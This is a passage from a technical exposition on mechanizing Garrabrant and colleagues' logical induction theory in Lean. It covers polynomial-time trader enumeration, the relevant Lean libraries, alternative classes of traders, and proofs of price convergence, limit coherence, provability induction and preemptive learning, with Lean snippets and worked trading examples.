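| 4 | 26 | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 37 (too slow) | 20 |
| 10 | 110 | 35 | 1,029 (too slow) | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,010 | 3,005 | over 10³⁰¹ (too slow) | over 10³⁰¹ (too slow) |

With this limit, A trades every day, while B trades only on days 1 to 4. The pair of B and f is still an efficient trader, although it doesn't do what B would do with unlimited time.

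C runs in polynomial time only if Q never stops, and no program can decide for every Q whether it stops. The list doesn't depend on the answer. To find C's order for day 10, a program runs C for at most 110 steps, so it always finishes.

The list includes every efficient trader, because each trader's machine always finishes within some polynomial time limit, and pairing the machine with that limit leaves the trader's orders unchanged. Any larger limit also works, so the limits nᶜ + c for c = 1, 2, 3 and so on are enough, since for every polynomial one of them is at least as large on every day n. Each entry then needs only two whole numbers, one for the machine and one for c.

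```lean
def clocked {Order : Type} (noTrade : Order)
    (run : ℕ → ℕ → ℕ → Option Order)
    (machine c n : ℕ) : Order :=
  (run machine n (n ^ c + c)).getD noTrade
```

The function `run` takes a machine's number, its input and a step limit. It returns an order if the machine writes a valid one within that limit. Otherwise, `getD` supplies the empty order.

An order for day n may not use prices from later days, and the simplest test is to look for later dates in the written formula. This test rejects price(φ, n + 1) − price(φ, n + 1), even though its value is always 0. It still excludes no trader, because if a formula's value does not depend on later prices, replacing each of them with 0 gives a formula that has the same value and passes the test.

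### What the theorems need

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the list includes every efficient trader and that every trader on it is efficient. The existence theorem needs only the first fact, because TradingFirm can combine any traders that one program can list, even if some are slow. A user of Lean could therefore skip proving the second, which requires a fast machine that calculates f(n) and counts the steps of M.

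The list can be much larger than necessary. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is calculated before they start. Such programs always stop, so a program can list them without any time limits. Every polynomial-time function is primitive recursive, because a program can calculate f(n) and then run M for that many steps. A market that no primitive recursive trader exploits is therefore a logical inductor, and we can prove this without showing that any program runs fast.

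The theorems about how logical inductors behave are harder in this respect. Most of them rely on a trader that would exploit any market with a certain fault. The proof works only if the trader runs in polynomial time, so someone has to prove that bound for each particular trader. Garrabrant and colleagues derive most of their theorems as corollaries of others, but about a dozen need their own traders.

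Some of these programs are very simple. For example, the trader that compares φ with "not not φ" writes the same formula every day, changing only the value of n. Most are more complicated, and the obvious rules for combining fast programs are false without extra conditions.

Composing two efficiently computable sequences doesn't always produce another one. The definition of efficient computability measures time in n itself, or equivalently in the length of n in unary (n strokes). A program can write 2ⁿ with n + 1 binary digits, so the sequence 2, 4, 8, ... is efficiently computable. But if φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, writing sentence number 2ⁿ may take a number of steps polynomial in 2ⁿ, which is above 10³⁰ on day 100. A formal version should supply the day n in unary and treat everything else as ordinary text. Each later stage of a program then has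 to run in time polynomial in the length of the text it receives.

A loop with a fast body is fast only if its intermediate results stay within a polynomial length. For example, joining a text to a copy of itself is quick, but doing so n times multiplies its length by 2ⁿ.

Other traders run slow programs for a limited time. For example, the proof about pseudorandom frequencies uses a trader that limits the number of shares it holds in unsettled sentences. It must determine which sentences the deductive process has settled, which may take very long. On day n it therefore runs the check for each of the days 1 to n, allowing n steps for each, which takes about n² steps in total. The trader eventually detects every settled sentence, though it may do so late.

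Traders can access old prices by the same method. The lemma on repeated investments uses a trader that runs the market's program for a limited number of steps to check whether its earlier investments have become safe.

Some theorems also involve a delay from day n to a later day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues allow the delay if a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), rather than in n, so f(n) = 2ⁿ qualifies. A trader may have to check on day m whether m is a value of f. It can do this by running the program for f on each k below m for at most h(m) steps, where h is the polynomial time limit. A run that takes longer cannot produce m, so the trader can ignore it.

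The lemma on repeated investments requires more than this. Its trader runs a family of other traders, and on day n it needs the orders of traders 1 to n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require one exponent c such that every trader in the family runs in time O(nᶜ). Without a shared exponent, trader k could take nᵏ steps on day n. Each trader would still run in polynomial time, but the nth would take nⁿ steps on day n, so the trader running the family would take more than polynomial time.

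A formal definition needs to be stricter, because O-notation can hide a different constant for each trader. If trader k takes 2ᵏ · n steps on day n, each trader runs in time O(n), but trader n takes 2ⁿ · n steps on day n. "Logical Induction" uses the phrase "uniformly bounded runtime" to exclude this. In Lean, a single polynomial in n would have to bound the running time of every trader active on day n. The proof also needs a universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description with at most a polynomial slowdown.

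### What the libraries contain

Mathlib defines polynomial time for a type of Turing machine that keeps its data in stacks. *Computable functions* lists the five parts of a proof that a function is computable in polynomial time: the machine, a matching of symbols for the input, another for the output, a polynomial, and a proof that the machine always gives the right output within the time limit set by the polynomial. One step may push or pop several symbols, but since a machine's program is finite, this changes its running time by at most a constant factor.

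The definition is precise enough for the paper, but using it takes many further lemmas. The older Lean 3 version of *Computable functions* listed two main theorems, both about the identity function. Verified zkEVM's *Polynomial Time Computations*, part of a cryptography library, extends Mathlib's definition to programs that can query an outside source. According to a comment there, the approach needs more background theory before it is practical to use.

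Mathlib covers more of computability without time limits. It can convert any partial recursive function into a Turing machine. At first, the machine was proved to give correct answers, but its states were drawn from an infinite set, and a Turing machine must have finitely many. The change *feat(computability/tm_to_partrec): prove finiteness* added the proof that finitely many are enough. The list of traders requires a result in the opposite direction, that running a given Turing machine for a given number of steps is computable in Mathlib's sense.

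To measure the speed of traders in Lean, we have to write them as data, such as Turing machines or texts in a small programming language, rather than as ordinary Lean functions. Bailey (2025), in *Complexity Theory in CSLib*, points out that it is unclear how to count the steps of an ordinary Lean function. Lean treats two functions as equal if they give the same output for every input, so a fast sorting function and a slow one are the same function, and no definition of running time can tell them apart.

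*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a library meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Its planned contents include Turing machines with limits on time and memory. It will also have its own programming language, Boole, which Bailey expects to make running times easier to analyse.

Complexitylib, another Lean library, already contains most of the general theory that the traders need. It is developed with AI assistance, and an automatic audit rejects unfinished proofs and added axioms. One theorem provides a universal machine with polynomial overhead. Another shows that Complexitylib's Turing machines and CSLib's can simulate each other with only a constant-factor slowdown, so both define the same class of polynomial-time problems.

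Complexitylib's proof of Cobham's theorem would probably save the most work. The theorem describes the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines. In its usual form, it starts with a few basic functions and builds new ones by composition and by recursion along the digits of a number. The recursion is allowed only if a function already in the class limits the size of the result, which excludes the loop that keeps doubling a text. One of the basic functions produces numbers about as long as the product of its inputs' lengths, which allows results of any polynomial length.

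With this theorem, a user could prove that a trader is efficient by building its program from approved parts, without designing a Turing machine. They would still have to encode sentences and trading formulas as bit strings and show that operations such as joining two formulas belong to the class, which is routine work that the paper doesn't do.

Complexitylib also includes the Cook–Levin theorem. By this theorem, if a program can check a problem's proposed solutions in polynomial time, the problem can be turned into the question of whether some formula built with "and", "or" and "not" can be true. The proof needs a program that writes a long formula in polynomial time, as a trader does. Lennard Gäher and Fabian Kunze proved the theorem in Rocq in 2021, using the λ-calculus, a minimal language in which every program is a function. A tool translates ordinary Rocq functions into this language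 and helps derive their running times. Frank Balbach's 2023 proof in Isabelle uses Turing machines directly.

In Bailey's discussion, Frederick Pu suggested an approach for Lean similar to the Rocq one. A user would write a program once in a small λ-calculus, treat it as an ordinary Lean function when reasoning about its results, and count its steps separately. This would keep the proof that a trader's strategy makes money apart from the proof that a program can write the strategy quickly.

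### Replacing polynomial time

The criterion doesn't depend on polynomial time in particular, so a formal version could use a class of traders that is easier to handle, but some of the theorems would then change in meaning.

| Class of traders | Is there still a computable market that none of them exploits? | Theorems about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Any class with stated closure properties | Yes, if a program can list traders that include the whole class | One proof covers every such class |
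| Primitive recursive | Yes, and it is also a logical inductor in the original sense | They cover more patterns but assume more about the market |
| Polynomial cost in a chosen language | Yes, if a program can list the traders | The same only if the costs agree with Turing machine time up to a polynomial |
| Linear or quadratic time | Yes | Some of the paper's proofs no longer work |

The first option postpones the problem. Each theorem would assume that the class of traders allows certain operations, such as joining formulas, repeating a step n times within a size limit, and running any program for n steps. In Lean, the class could be a structure that begins like this:

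```lean
structure TraderClass (Trader : Type) where
  mem : Trader → Prop
  list : ℕ → Trader
  covers : ∀ T, mem T → ∃ k, list k = T
```

The existence theorem would use this list and a proof that it is computable. The other theorems would use the closure properties, which would be added as further fields. One person could then work on the financial arguments while another proved the properties for polynomial time.

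The closure properties could assume too much. If they allowed traders to use the result of any computable function without delay, every computable trader would belong to the class. Any computable market can be exploited by some computable trader, so no class would meet the conditions, and every theorem about such classes would be vacuously true. The best protection is to prove early that at least one class satisfies the conditions.

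Primitive recursive traders would be a good first example. Mathlib already has proofs that primitive recursive functions are closed under composition and recursion, with no limits on the size of intermediate results. It also has a primitive recursive function that runs any partial recursive program up to a given limit, which a trader needs to wait for slow results. A family of traders must come from a single primitive recursive program that takes both k and n as inputs, because a function can be primitive recursive in n for each fixed k without being primitive recursive in both. The Ackermann function Ack(k, n) is an example, since it grows too fast as a function of both numbers.

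Allowing all primitive recursive traders strengthens the existence theorem, since the market has to withstand more traders. The theorems about behaviour then apply only to markets that are safe from all of these traders. Suppose a user proves that every market with a certain fault loses to some primitive recursive trader. A logical inductor in the paper's sense might still have the fault, because it only has to be safe from polynomial-time traders. To prove the original theorem, the user has to show that the trader runs in polynomial time. Without that step, they can still prove that some computable market has all the listed properties, but not that every logical inductor does.

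In return, the market learns more patterns on time. One of the paper's theorems covers polynomial-time traders. If a fast program lists provable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., the price of φₙ on day n tends to $1. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences form two more such lists, so the market also learns to price two new sentences correctly each day. It can also learn to price sentence number n² or 10n³ + 3 correctly on day n. With primitive recursive traders, it can do this for sentence number 2ⁿ too.

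With primitive recursive traders, the result about unpredictable sentences would apply in fewer cases. If no efficient strategy, even one that can see the prices, finds a pattern in the claims "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7", a logical inductor's probability for the nth claim on day n approaches 10%. But a primitive recursive trader can calculate the digit, so a market that withstands such traders has to give the true claims probabilities near 1 and the false ones probabilities near 0. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digits at positions Ack(n, n) as their example. Ack(n, n) grows faster than any primitive recursive function, so unless there is a shortcut for finding these digits, the probability of a 7 still approaches 10%.

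The market also becomes slower. Its program can't be primitive recursive, because traders that can calculate today's prices would exploit it, as with computable traders.

A language that counts steps could preserve the original theorems exactly, but a careless definition would change them. CSLib analyses algorithms such as merge sort by returning a step count with each result, and the programmer decides where to increase the count. This works well for studying one algorithm, but it can't define the class of efficient traders. A programmer could count LIA's calculation of a sentence's price today as a single step, so every computable trader would have a version classed as efficient.

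Algolean, a Lean framework for analysing algorithms, makes users declare in advance the basic operations and how much each one counts. To define a class of traders, the language would also have to prevent programs from doing anything else. The declared counts must also be realistic. If multiplication always counts as one step, a program can start with 2 and square it n times, producing a number with 2ⁿ + 1 binary digits in n steps. A Turing machine could not write down the result in polynomial time. Complexitylib avoids this problem in its own model of a computer with numbered memory cells by counting more steps for operations on longer numbers. It includes a proof that this model and Turing machines solve the same problems in polynomial time.

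Stricter time limits have the opposite effect from primitive recursion. With a limit of n² steps, the existence proof still works, but the printed proof of desideratum 6, which prevents unjustified certainty, would fail. Garrabrant and colleagues estimate that the trader in that proof takes about n³ log n steps to write its formulas. The theorem might still be provable with a faster trader. The traders used to prove coherence in the limit need only about log n steps once the prices have converged.

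Changing the permitted formulas would raise similar questions. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest allowing only orders that are piecewise linear in the prices. Such orders are continuous, so MarketMaker could still set prices against them. But the trader in the convergence proof multiplies the number of shares it can still buy by a measure of how low today's price is, and both factors depend on prices. Their product is not piecewise linear, so the proof would need a different trader, even though the original is fast enough.

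## Convergence, coherence and learning theorems before they are proved

Most proofs about logical inductors work by contradiction, like the argument about φ and "not not φ". Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that a market lacks some good property, then design an efficient trader that exploits the fault.

The trader's program may contain a number that nobody can calculate, such as the day after which a price stays within a cent of its limit, because the argument only requires that such a program exists. In Lean, a proof would obtain the number from the assumption that the market has the fault and use it as a constant.

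### Prices converge

The most basic of these theorems is that the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ). If it didn't, there would be rational numbers p and ε > 0 such that the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days and above p + ε on infinitely many others. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below p − ε and sell it above p + ε, gaining at least 2ε each time.

This strategy breaks the rules, because its orders jump from nothing to a full share. It also has to limit its purchases. Suppose a trader keeps buying while the price is 30 cents and sells everything at 70 cents, buying 10 shares in the first round, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. The first two rounds earn $4 and $40. Buying the shares for the third costs $300, which leaves the trader at −$256 in worlds where φ is false. If the rounds keep growing like this, its net worth has no lower limit.

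To make the orders continuous, Garrabrant and colleagues use a gradual test of whether one number is greater than another:

Ind_δ(x > y) = max(0, min(1, (x − y)/δ)).

The continuous threshold indicator Ind_δ(x > y) is 0 if x is at most y, rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x increases from y to y + δ, and is 1 for larger x. It uses only operations that expressible features allow. Ind_δ(x < y) is the same with x and y swapped.

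Each day, the trader calculates two numbers from the price of φ:

a = Ind_{ε/2}(price < p − ε/2)

b = Ind_{ε/2}(price > p + ε/2)

The first is 1 when the price is p − ε or less, and the second is 1 when the price is p + ε or more. Both are 0 when the price is within ε/2 of p. If the trader held H shares yesterday, it now orders

(1 − H) · a − H · b

shares. It therefore never buys more than 1 − H shares or sells more than H. Its new holdings are

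H + (1 − H) · a − H · b = a · 1 + b · 0 + (1 − a − b) · H.

Since a and b are never both positive, their sum is at most 1, and the right-hand side is a weighted average of 1, 0 and H. The trader starts with no shares, so its holdings stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose p = 0.5, ε = 0.2, and the price alternates between 30 and 70 cents. The trader makes no trade on day 1.

| Day | Price | a | b | Shares bought | Shares held | Cash |
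|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −$0.30 |
| 3 | $0.70 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | $0.40 |
| 4 | $0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | $0.10 |
| 5 | $0.70 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | $0.80 |

Each cycle adds 40 cents, and the trader never has more than 30 cents at risk. If the price on day 2 were 35 cents, a would be 1/2 and the trader would buy half a share.

For the general case, let tᵢ be the number of shares the trader buys on day i (negative for a sale) and qᵢ the price that day. After n days the trader holds hₙ = t₁ + ... + tₙ shares, and its cash is

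−(t₁q₁ + ... + tₙqₙ) = t₁(p − q₁) + ... + tₙ(p − qₙ) − p · hₙ.

The trader buys only when the price is at least ε/2 below p and sells only when it is at least ε/2 above p. Each product tᵢ(p − qᵢ) is therefore at least |tᵢ| · ε/2. Since hₙ is at most 1,

cash ≥ (ε/2) · (|t₁| + ... + |tₙ|) − p.

The shares can't have negative value, so the trader's net worth is at least this much in every world and never falls below −p. The trader holds one share whenever the price is below p − ε and none whenever it is above p + ε. Both happen infinitely often, so the total number of shares traded grows without limit, and so does the net worth. In the example, this bound rises by 20 cents a cycle, half the true gain, because we calculate it as if each price were only ε/2 away from p.

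Most of this is easy to write in Lean. For instance, the proof that one day's trade keeps the holdings between 0 and 1 could look like this:

```lean
theorem step_bounds (a b h : ℚ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b)
    (hab : a + b ≤ 1) (h0 : 0 ≤ h) (h1 : h ≤ 1) :
    0 ≤ a + h * (1 - a - b) ∧ a + h * (1 - a - b) ≤ 1 := by
  have hc : 0 ≤ 1 - a - b := by linarith
  constructor
  · nlinarith [mul_nonneg h0 hc]
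  · nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sub_nonneg.2 h1) hc]
```

Mathlib also has the argument's starting point, that a bounded sequence converges unless it moves back and forth across some interval infinitely often. Probability theorists use almost the same strategy of buying low and selling high to prove Joseph Doob's theorem that a player's fortune in a fair game converges under certain conditions.

### A formula that triples every day

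*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* notes that a Lean proof depends on carefully handling details that may look trivial to people. One such detail is the length of this trader's formula. Garrabrant and colleagues call the trader efficient because its 3n + 2 equations are quick to write, but this is correct only if the equations can refer to each other by name.

Let Hₙ be the formula for the holdings after day n. The printed equations define it as yesterday's holdings plus today's order:

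Hₙ = Hₙ₋₁ + (1 − Hₙ₋₁) · aₙ − Hₙ₋₁ · bₙ.

The previous day's formula appears three times on the right. Written out without names, H₂ contains three copies of H₁, H₃ contains nine, and H₂₀ contains 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion. The length grows exponentially, so no program can write out these formulas in polynomial time. The trader in the first theorem is therefore not efficient if expressions have the simple type given earlier, which has no names.

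The notation with names in the paper's appendix avoids this, because a trader can copy all the definitions from its previous orders before adding today's. The appendix calls this dynamic programming and says it may raise the degree of the polynomial. Someone who reads only the main proof could easily miss this technique.

For this trader, some algebra also solves the problem. The weighted average above contains yesterday's holdings only once:

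Hₙ = aₙ + Hₙ₋₁ · (1 − aₙ − bₙ).

The order can be written as aₙ − Hₙ₋₁ · (aₙ + bₙ), which also contains them once. Each day now adds a fixed amount of text, apart from the digits of the day number, so the length of the formula is at most about n log n. With the earlier type of expressions, the definition is short:

```lean
def holdings {S : Type} (a b : ℕ → Feature S) : ℕ → Feature S
  | 0 => .const 0
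  | n + 1 => .add (a n) (.mul (holdings a b n)
      (.add (.const 1) (.mul (.const (-1)) (.add (a n) (b n)))))
```

The name "holdings" appears only once on the right-hand side, so the expression grows by the same number of operations each day. A user could check convergence with this type and postpone the notation with names, but some of the later traders need it.

### The limiting prices are coherent

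Once prices converge, one can ask whether their limits obey the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. If the theory proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
2. If the theory proves "not φ", then P∞(φ) = 0.
3. If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

A price can fail the third condition by being too low or too high, so the proof uses four traders.

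| The theory proves | Fault in the limiting prices | Daily trade | Payout of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | φ costs less than 1 − ε | Buy φ | $1 |
| not φ | φ costs more than ε | Sell φ | $0 |
| not both φ and ψ | "φ or ψ" is more than ε cheaper than φ and ψ together | Buy "φ or ψ", sell φ and ψ | $0 in total |
| not both φ and ψ | "φ or ψ" is more than ε dearer than φ and ψ together | Sell "φ or ψ", buy φ and ψ | $0 in total |

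Suppose φ and ψ exclude each other, and the limiting prices are 30 cents for φ, 40 cents for ψ and 60 cents for "φ or ψ". The third trader buys a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents. If φ or ψ is true, it receives $1 for its share of "φ or ψ" and owes $1 on the one that is true. If both are false, it receives nothing and owes nothing. It keeps the 10 cents either way and can repeat the trade the next day.

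Each trader waits until a day s by which the prices are close enough to their limits for the fault to show and every plausible world obeys the logical fact in the first column. It then gains at least ε a day in every plausible world. Its order is the same every day apart from the date, so a program can write it in about log n steps. In the shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as the standard Dutch book argument translated into the language of traders.

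The deductive process need not list φ itself, only sentences that together imply it by propositional logic. By the compactness theorem, finitely many of these sentences are enough to imply φ, so there is a day s by which the process has listed them all. Several later proofs use the same fact, so it would be worth proving once in Lean as a lemma: if every world that makes true every sentence the process ever lists also makes φ true, then from some day on every plausible world makes φ true.

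The printed calculation for the third trader also contains a slip. One line uses the truth value of "not (φ and ψ)" instead of that of "φ or ψ", though the next line has the right sentence.

### From coherent prices to a probability measure

The full theorem is that the limiting prices define a probability measure on the set of all worlds consistent with the theory, which goes beyond the three conditions. If the theory includes the axioms of first-order logic, each world is a complete theory that extends the original one and settles every sentence. A limiting price of 70 cents for an undecided sentence then means that the complete theories containing that sentence have a total probability of 70%.

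Garrabrant and colleagues cite Gaifman's 1964 paper for this step instead of proving it. A machine-checked version would need a proof, which takes four stages.

Let [φ] be the set of consistent worlds in which φ is true. We want to give this set the probability P∞(φ), which requires that two sentences with the same set have the same limiting price. If [φ] = [ψ], the theory proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, so it proves "φ or not ψ" and that φ and "not ψ" are not both true. By conditions 1 and 3, P∞(φ) + P∞(not ψ) = 1. The same argument with ψ in place of φ gives P∞(ψ) + P∞(not ψ) = 1, so the two prices are equal.

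Condition 3 then shows that probabilities add up for two sets that don't overlap, and hence for any finite number of them. A measure must also do this for an infinite sequence of sets. Suppose [φ] is the union of non-overlapping sets [φ₁], [φ₂], [φ₃] and so on. If no finite number of them covered [φ], then for every k some consistent world would make φ true and φ₁, ..., φₖ all false. By compactness, a single consistent world would make φ true and every φₖ false. That world would belong to [φ] but to none of the sets, which contradicts [φ] being their union. So finitely many of the sets cover [φ]. Since the sets don't overlap, the rest are empty, and the infinite sum has only finitely many nonzero terms.

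The last stage applies Carathéodory's extension theorem, which extends such an assignment from the sets [φ] to all sets built from them by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. Mathlib has a version of this theorem, and it also has Tychonoff's theorem, which gives the compactness that the third stage needs. The remaining work is to connect sentences and prices to Mathlib's general definitions.

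The larger collection includes events that no single sentence describes. For each number n, Peano arithmetic can prove or disprove that n encodes a proof of a contradiction from its axioms. If arithmetic is consistent, no n does, so each sentence "n does not encode such a proof" has a limiting probability of 1. The event that all these sentences hold also has probability 1, because there are only countably many of them. But the single sentence "no number encodes such a proof" is undecided, and its limiting probability is below 1. The difference is the probability of the complete theories in which some number encodes such a proof, although 0, 1, 2 and every other number one can write down does not.

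None of the learning theorems below depends on this measure. A mechanization could first state limit coherence as the three conditions and add the measure later.

### Believing a theorem before its proof arrives

Limit coherence is a weak guarantee for provable sentences. A program could satisfy the first two conditions by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof appears. Demski published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of logical inductors is that their beliefs become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

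Their basic result of this kind is called provability induction. If a polynomial-time program lists theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ..., then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the program lists sentences that the theory refutes, their prices on the corresponding days tend to 0.

Suppose a program called prg takes a very long time to run but always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the theory cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) = 0 or prg(n) = 1 or prg(n) = 2". The theory can still prove each φₙ by proving the value of prg(n). Because each φₙ is provable and can be written without running prg, a logical inductor gives φₙ a probability close to 1 on day n, once n is large enough. If the run for input n ends on day 2ⁿ, the inductor assigns φ₅₀ a probability on day 50, more than 10¹⁵ days before the proof arrives.

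Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to trust the next ones. The theorem gives no figure for how many verified cases a market needs.

### Money tied up in unproved theorems

To prove provability induction, suppose that the price of φₙ on day n is below 1 − ε infinitely often. Each of these sentences will turn out to be worth $1, but if a trader buys them all, the proofs may take so long that its possible losses grow without limit.

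For example, suppose each φₙ costs 50 cents on day n, and the deductive process proves it on day 4n. A trader who buys a share every day has spent $200 by day 400. The process has proved only the first 100 sentences, so if the sentences are unrelated, the other 300 shares are worthless in some plausible worlds. The trader's net worth in those worlds is −$100. On day 4,000 it is −$1,000. Every purchase eventually earns 50 cents, but the trader does not exploit the market, because its plausible net worth has no lower limit.

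The trader therefore has to wait for old purchases to become safe before making new ones. Its holdings in sentences that it has not yet seen the process settle never total more than one share. If it detects each settlement immediately, it buys φ₁ on day 1, φ₄ on day 4, φ₁₆ on day 16 and so on. Its net worth never falls below −$0.50, and it gains $0.50 each time a proof arrives.

These gains can be extremely slow. If the process proves φₙ on day 2ⁿ instead, the trader buys on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The proof of the fifth sentence it buys arrives on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. This still counts as exploitation, because the criterion does not depend on speed. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed their traders to keep the proofs simple, and that a cleverer trader could exploit the same fault faster.

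The exact order on day n is

tₙ = βₙ · Ind_{ε/2}(price of φₙ < 1 − ε/2),

where βₙ is 1 minus the number of shares that may still be unsettled. To keep this number up to date, the trader uses the time-limited check described earlier, which never reports a proof that doesn't exist.

In any plausible world, the shares known to be settled have gained at least ε/2 each, because the trader paid at most 1 − ε/2 for them. The others can lose at most $1 in total. The trader's net worth is therefore at least

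(ε/2) · (number of settled shares) − 1.

It remains to show that the number of settled shares grows without limit. Suppose the trader bought only a finite number of shares in total. Then its purchases after some day m would add up to less than 1/2. Eventually it would detect that everything it bought up to day m had been settled, and from then on βₙ would be above 1/2. The next time the price of φₙ fell below 1 − ε, the trader would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction. So the trader buys infinitely many shares in total, and since the process eventually settles every sentence, the number of settled shares also grows without limit.

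In the main text, Garrabrant and colleagues derive provability induction from their theorem on pseudorandom frequencies by setting the frequency to 100%. A direct proof needs the same trader but no definition of pseudorandomness, so it would probably be simpler to mechanize.

### A general lemma about returns

Many other proofs face the same difficulty with delayed profits. The appendix deals with it once, in the lemma on repeated investments mentioned earlier. A trader's magnitude, α, is the total number of shares it ever buys or sells. A trader has an ε return on investment if, in every world consistent with the theory, its net worth in the limit is at least ε · α.

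Take a family of traders T¹, T², T³, ... that a single trader can run, where trader k makes no trades before day k. Suppose they all have an ε return on investment for the same ε, and an efficient program can output a formula for each trader's magnitude αₖ in terms of prices up to day k. Then, by the lemma, αₖ must tend to 0 in a logical inductor. This means no efficient method can keep finding investments of substantial size with a guaranteed return.

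The proof combines the family into one trader, which multiplies all the trades of Tᵏ by a factor βₖ. We can assume that no magnitude is greater than 1, because the trader can divide the orders of Tᵏ by max(1, αₖ), which is exactly what safe division allows. The factor is

βₖ = 1 − (the sum of βᵢαᵢ over all earlier traders i whose investments are still open on day k).

If every αₖ is 1/2 and nothing has paid off yet, the factors are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The total magnitude of the open investments is then 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ..., which never exceeds 1.

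An investment closes when two conditions hold. The trader Tᵏ must have at most (ε/3) · αₖ of its trading left to do, and its net worth must be at least (2ε/3) · αₖ in every plausible world. Its remaining trades can then lose at most half of this profit, so (ε/3) · αₖ is safe. Since the open investments can lose at most $1 in total, the combined trader's net worth is at least

(ε/3) · (the sum of βₖαₖ over closed investments) − 1.

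If αₖ did not tend to 0, this sum would grow without limit, for the same reason as the number of settled shares above.

A proof assistant would require more detail about when an investment closes. The definition of return on investment covers only worlds consistent with the whole theory, but an investment closes on the basis of all the worlds plausible on a particular day, including some that the theory will later rule out. *Logical Induction* states without proof that the required day exists. To prove this, let m₀ be a day after which Tᵏ has at most (ε/6) · αₖ of its trading left. In every world consistent with the theory, the net worth of Tᵏ on day m₀ is then at least (5ε/6) · αₖ. This net worth depends on the truth values of finitely many sentences, so by compactness there is a later day m on which every plausible world gives those sentences truth values that the theory allows. The trades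 between m₀ and m can lose at most (ε/6) · αₖ, so on day m the net worth is at least (2ε/3) · αₖ in every plausible world.

The factors βₖ also show why the notation with names matters. If every investment stays open for two days, then

βₖ = 1 − βₖ₋₁αₖ₋₁ − βₖ₋₂αₖ₋₂,

and the number of copies of β₁ in the written-out formula follows the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, .... The formula for β₅₀ would contain more than 12 billion. The algebra that shortened the convergence trader's formula doesn't remove the repetition here, whereas a list of named definitions needs only one new line for each factor.

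Provability induction has a short proof using this lemma. Let Tᵏ buy Ind_{ε/2}(price of φₖ < 1 − ε/2) shares of φₖ on day k and do nothing else. Its magnitude αₖ is the value of this indicator. It pays at most 1 − ε/2 per share and every share turns out to be worth $1, so it has an ε/2 return on investment. By the lemma, αₖ tends to 0. But αₖ is 1 whenever φₖ costs less than 1 − ε on day k, so φₖ can cost that little for only finitely many k.

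### Learning on time what the market will learn later

The appendix uses the lemma to prove a broader result, preemptive learning. Suppose that for every φₙ on an efficiently computable list, the market price of φₙ reaches 90 cents on day n or later. Then the price of φₙ on day n can't be below 90 cents by a fixed margin for infinitely many n. If it were, trader k could buy φₖ at the low price on day k and sell it after the price rose. It would end with no shares, so its profit wouldn't depend on whether φₖ was true. The trader's magnitude, the total number of shares it trades, is twice its first purchase, so it can calculate this on day k, as the lemma requires.

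Preemptive learning gives a second proof of convergence. If every φₙ is the same sentence φ, the theorem implies that the lowest level to which the price of φ keeps returning equals the highest, so the price has a limit.

By a companion theorem, persistence of knowledge, if the limiting prices of the sentences approach an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities, then for large n the price of φₙ stays close to the nth probability from day n onwards. Garrabrant and colleagues assign one trader to each day rather than one to each sentence, because a trader for a single sentence might have to buy and sell many times, and nobody could predict its magnitude. Trader k buys all the underpriced sentences among the first k and sells them as a bundle when all their prices have recovered.

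The appendix proves both theorems for combinations of sentences as well as for single ones, which leads to a version of provability induction for combinations. If an efficient program lists combinations of bounded size that are worth exactly b dollars in every world consistent with the theory, the price of the nth combination on day n tends to b dollars. For the program prg, one share each of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" together are worth exactly $1, because prg(n) has exactly one of these values. The three prices on day n therefore add up to nearly $1 when n is large, long before anyone can tell which sentence is true.

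Several theorems about computation follow from choosing suitable lists of sentences. If an efficient program lists Turing machines that all halt, the probability on day n that the nth machine halts tends to 1. If the program instead lists machines that never halt, the probability on day n that the nth machine halts within f(n) steps tends to 0, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. For any such f, the probability on day n that the theory has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols also tends to 1. The proof of each theorem takes a few lines on paper, because the theory proves every true statement about a finished computation. In Lean, that fact would need its own proof, which involves encoding programs as formulas and constructing derivations inside the theory.

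A mechanization could therefore take either of two routes. The separate proofs of convergence and limit coherence are a good place to start because their traders are simple and don't have to search for proofs. The appendix route begins with the lemma on returns, then proves preemptive learning, convergence, persistence and the results for combinations, in that order. It takes longer to reach the first theorem, but many of the later proofs then don't have to limit the trader's losses again.

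## Frequencies, undecided sentences and added axioms

Provability induction covers lists made up entirely of theorems. Most lists mix true and false sentences, and a reasoner who can't yet tell which are true can at best be well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often the sentences are true.

### Bias over a whole list

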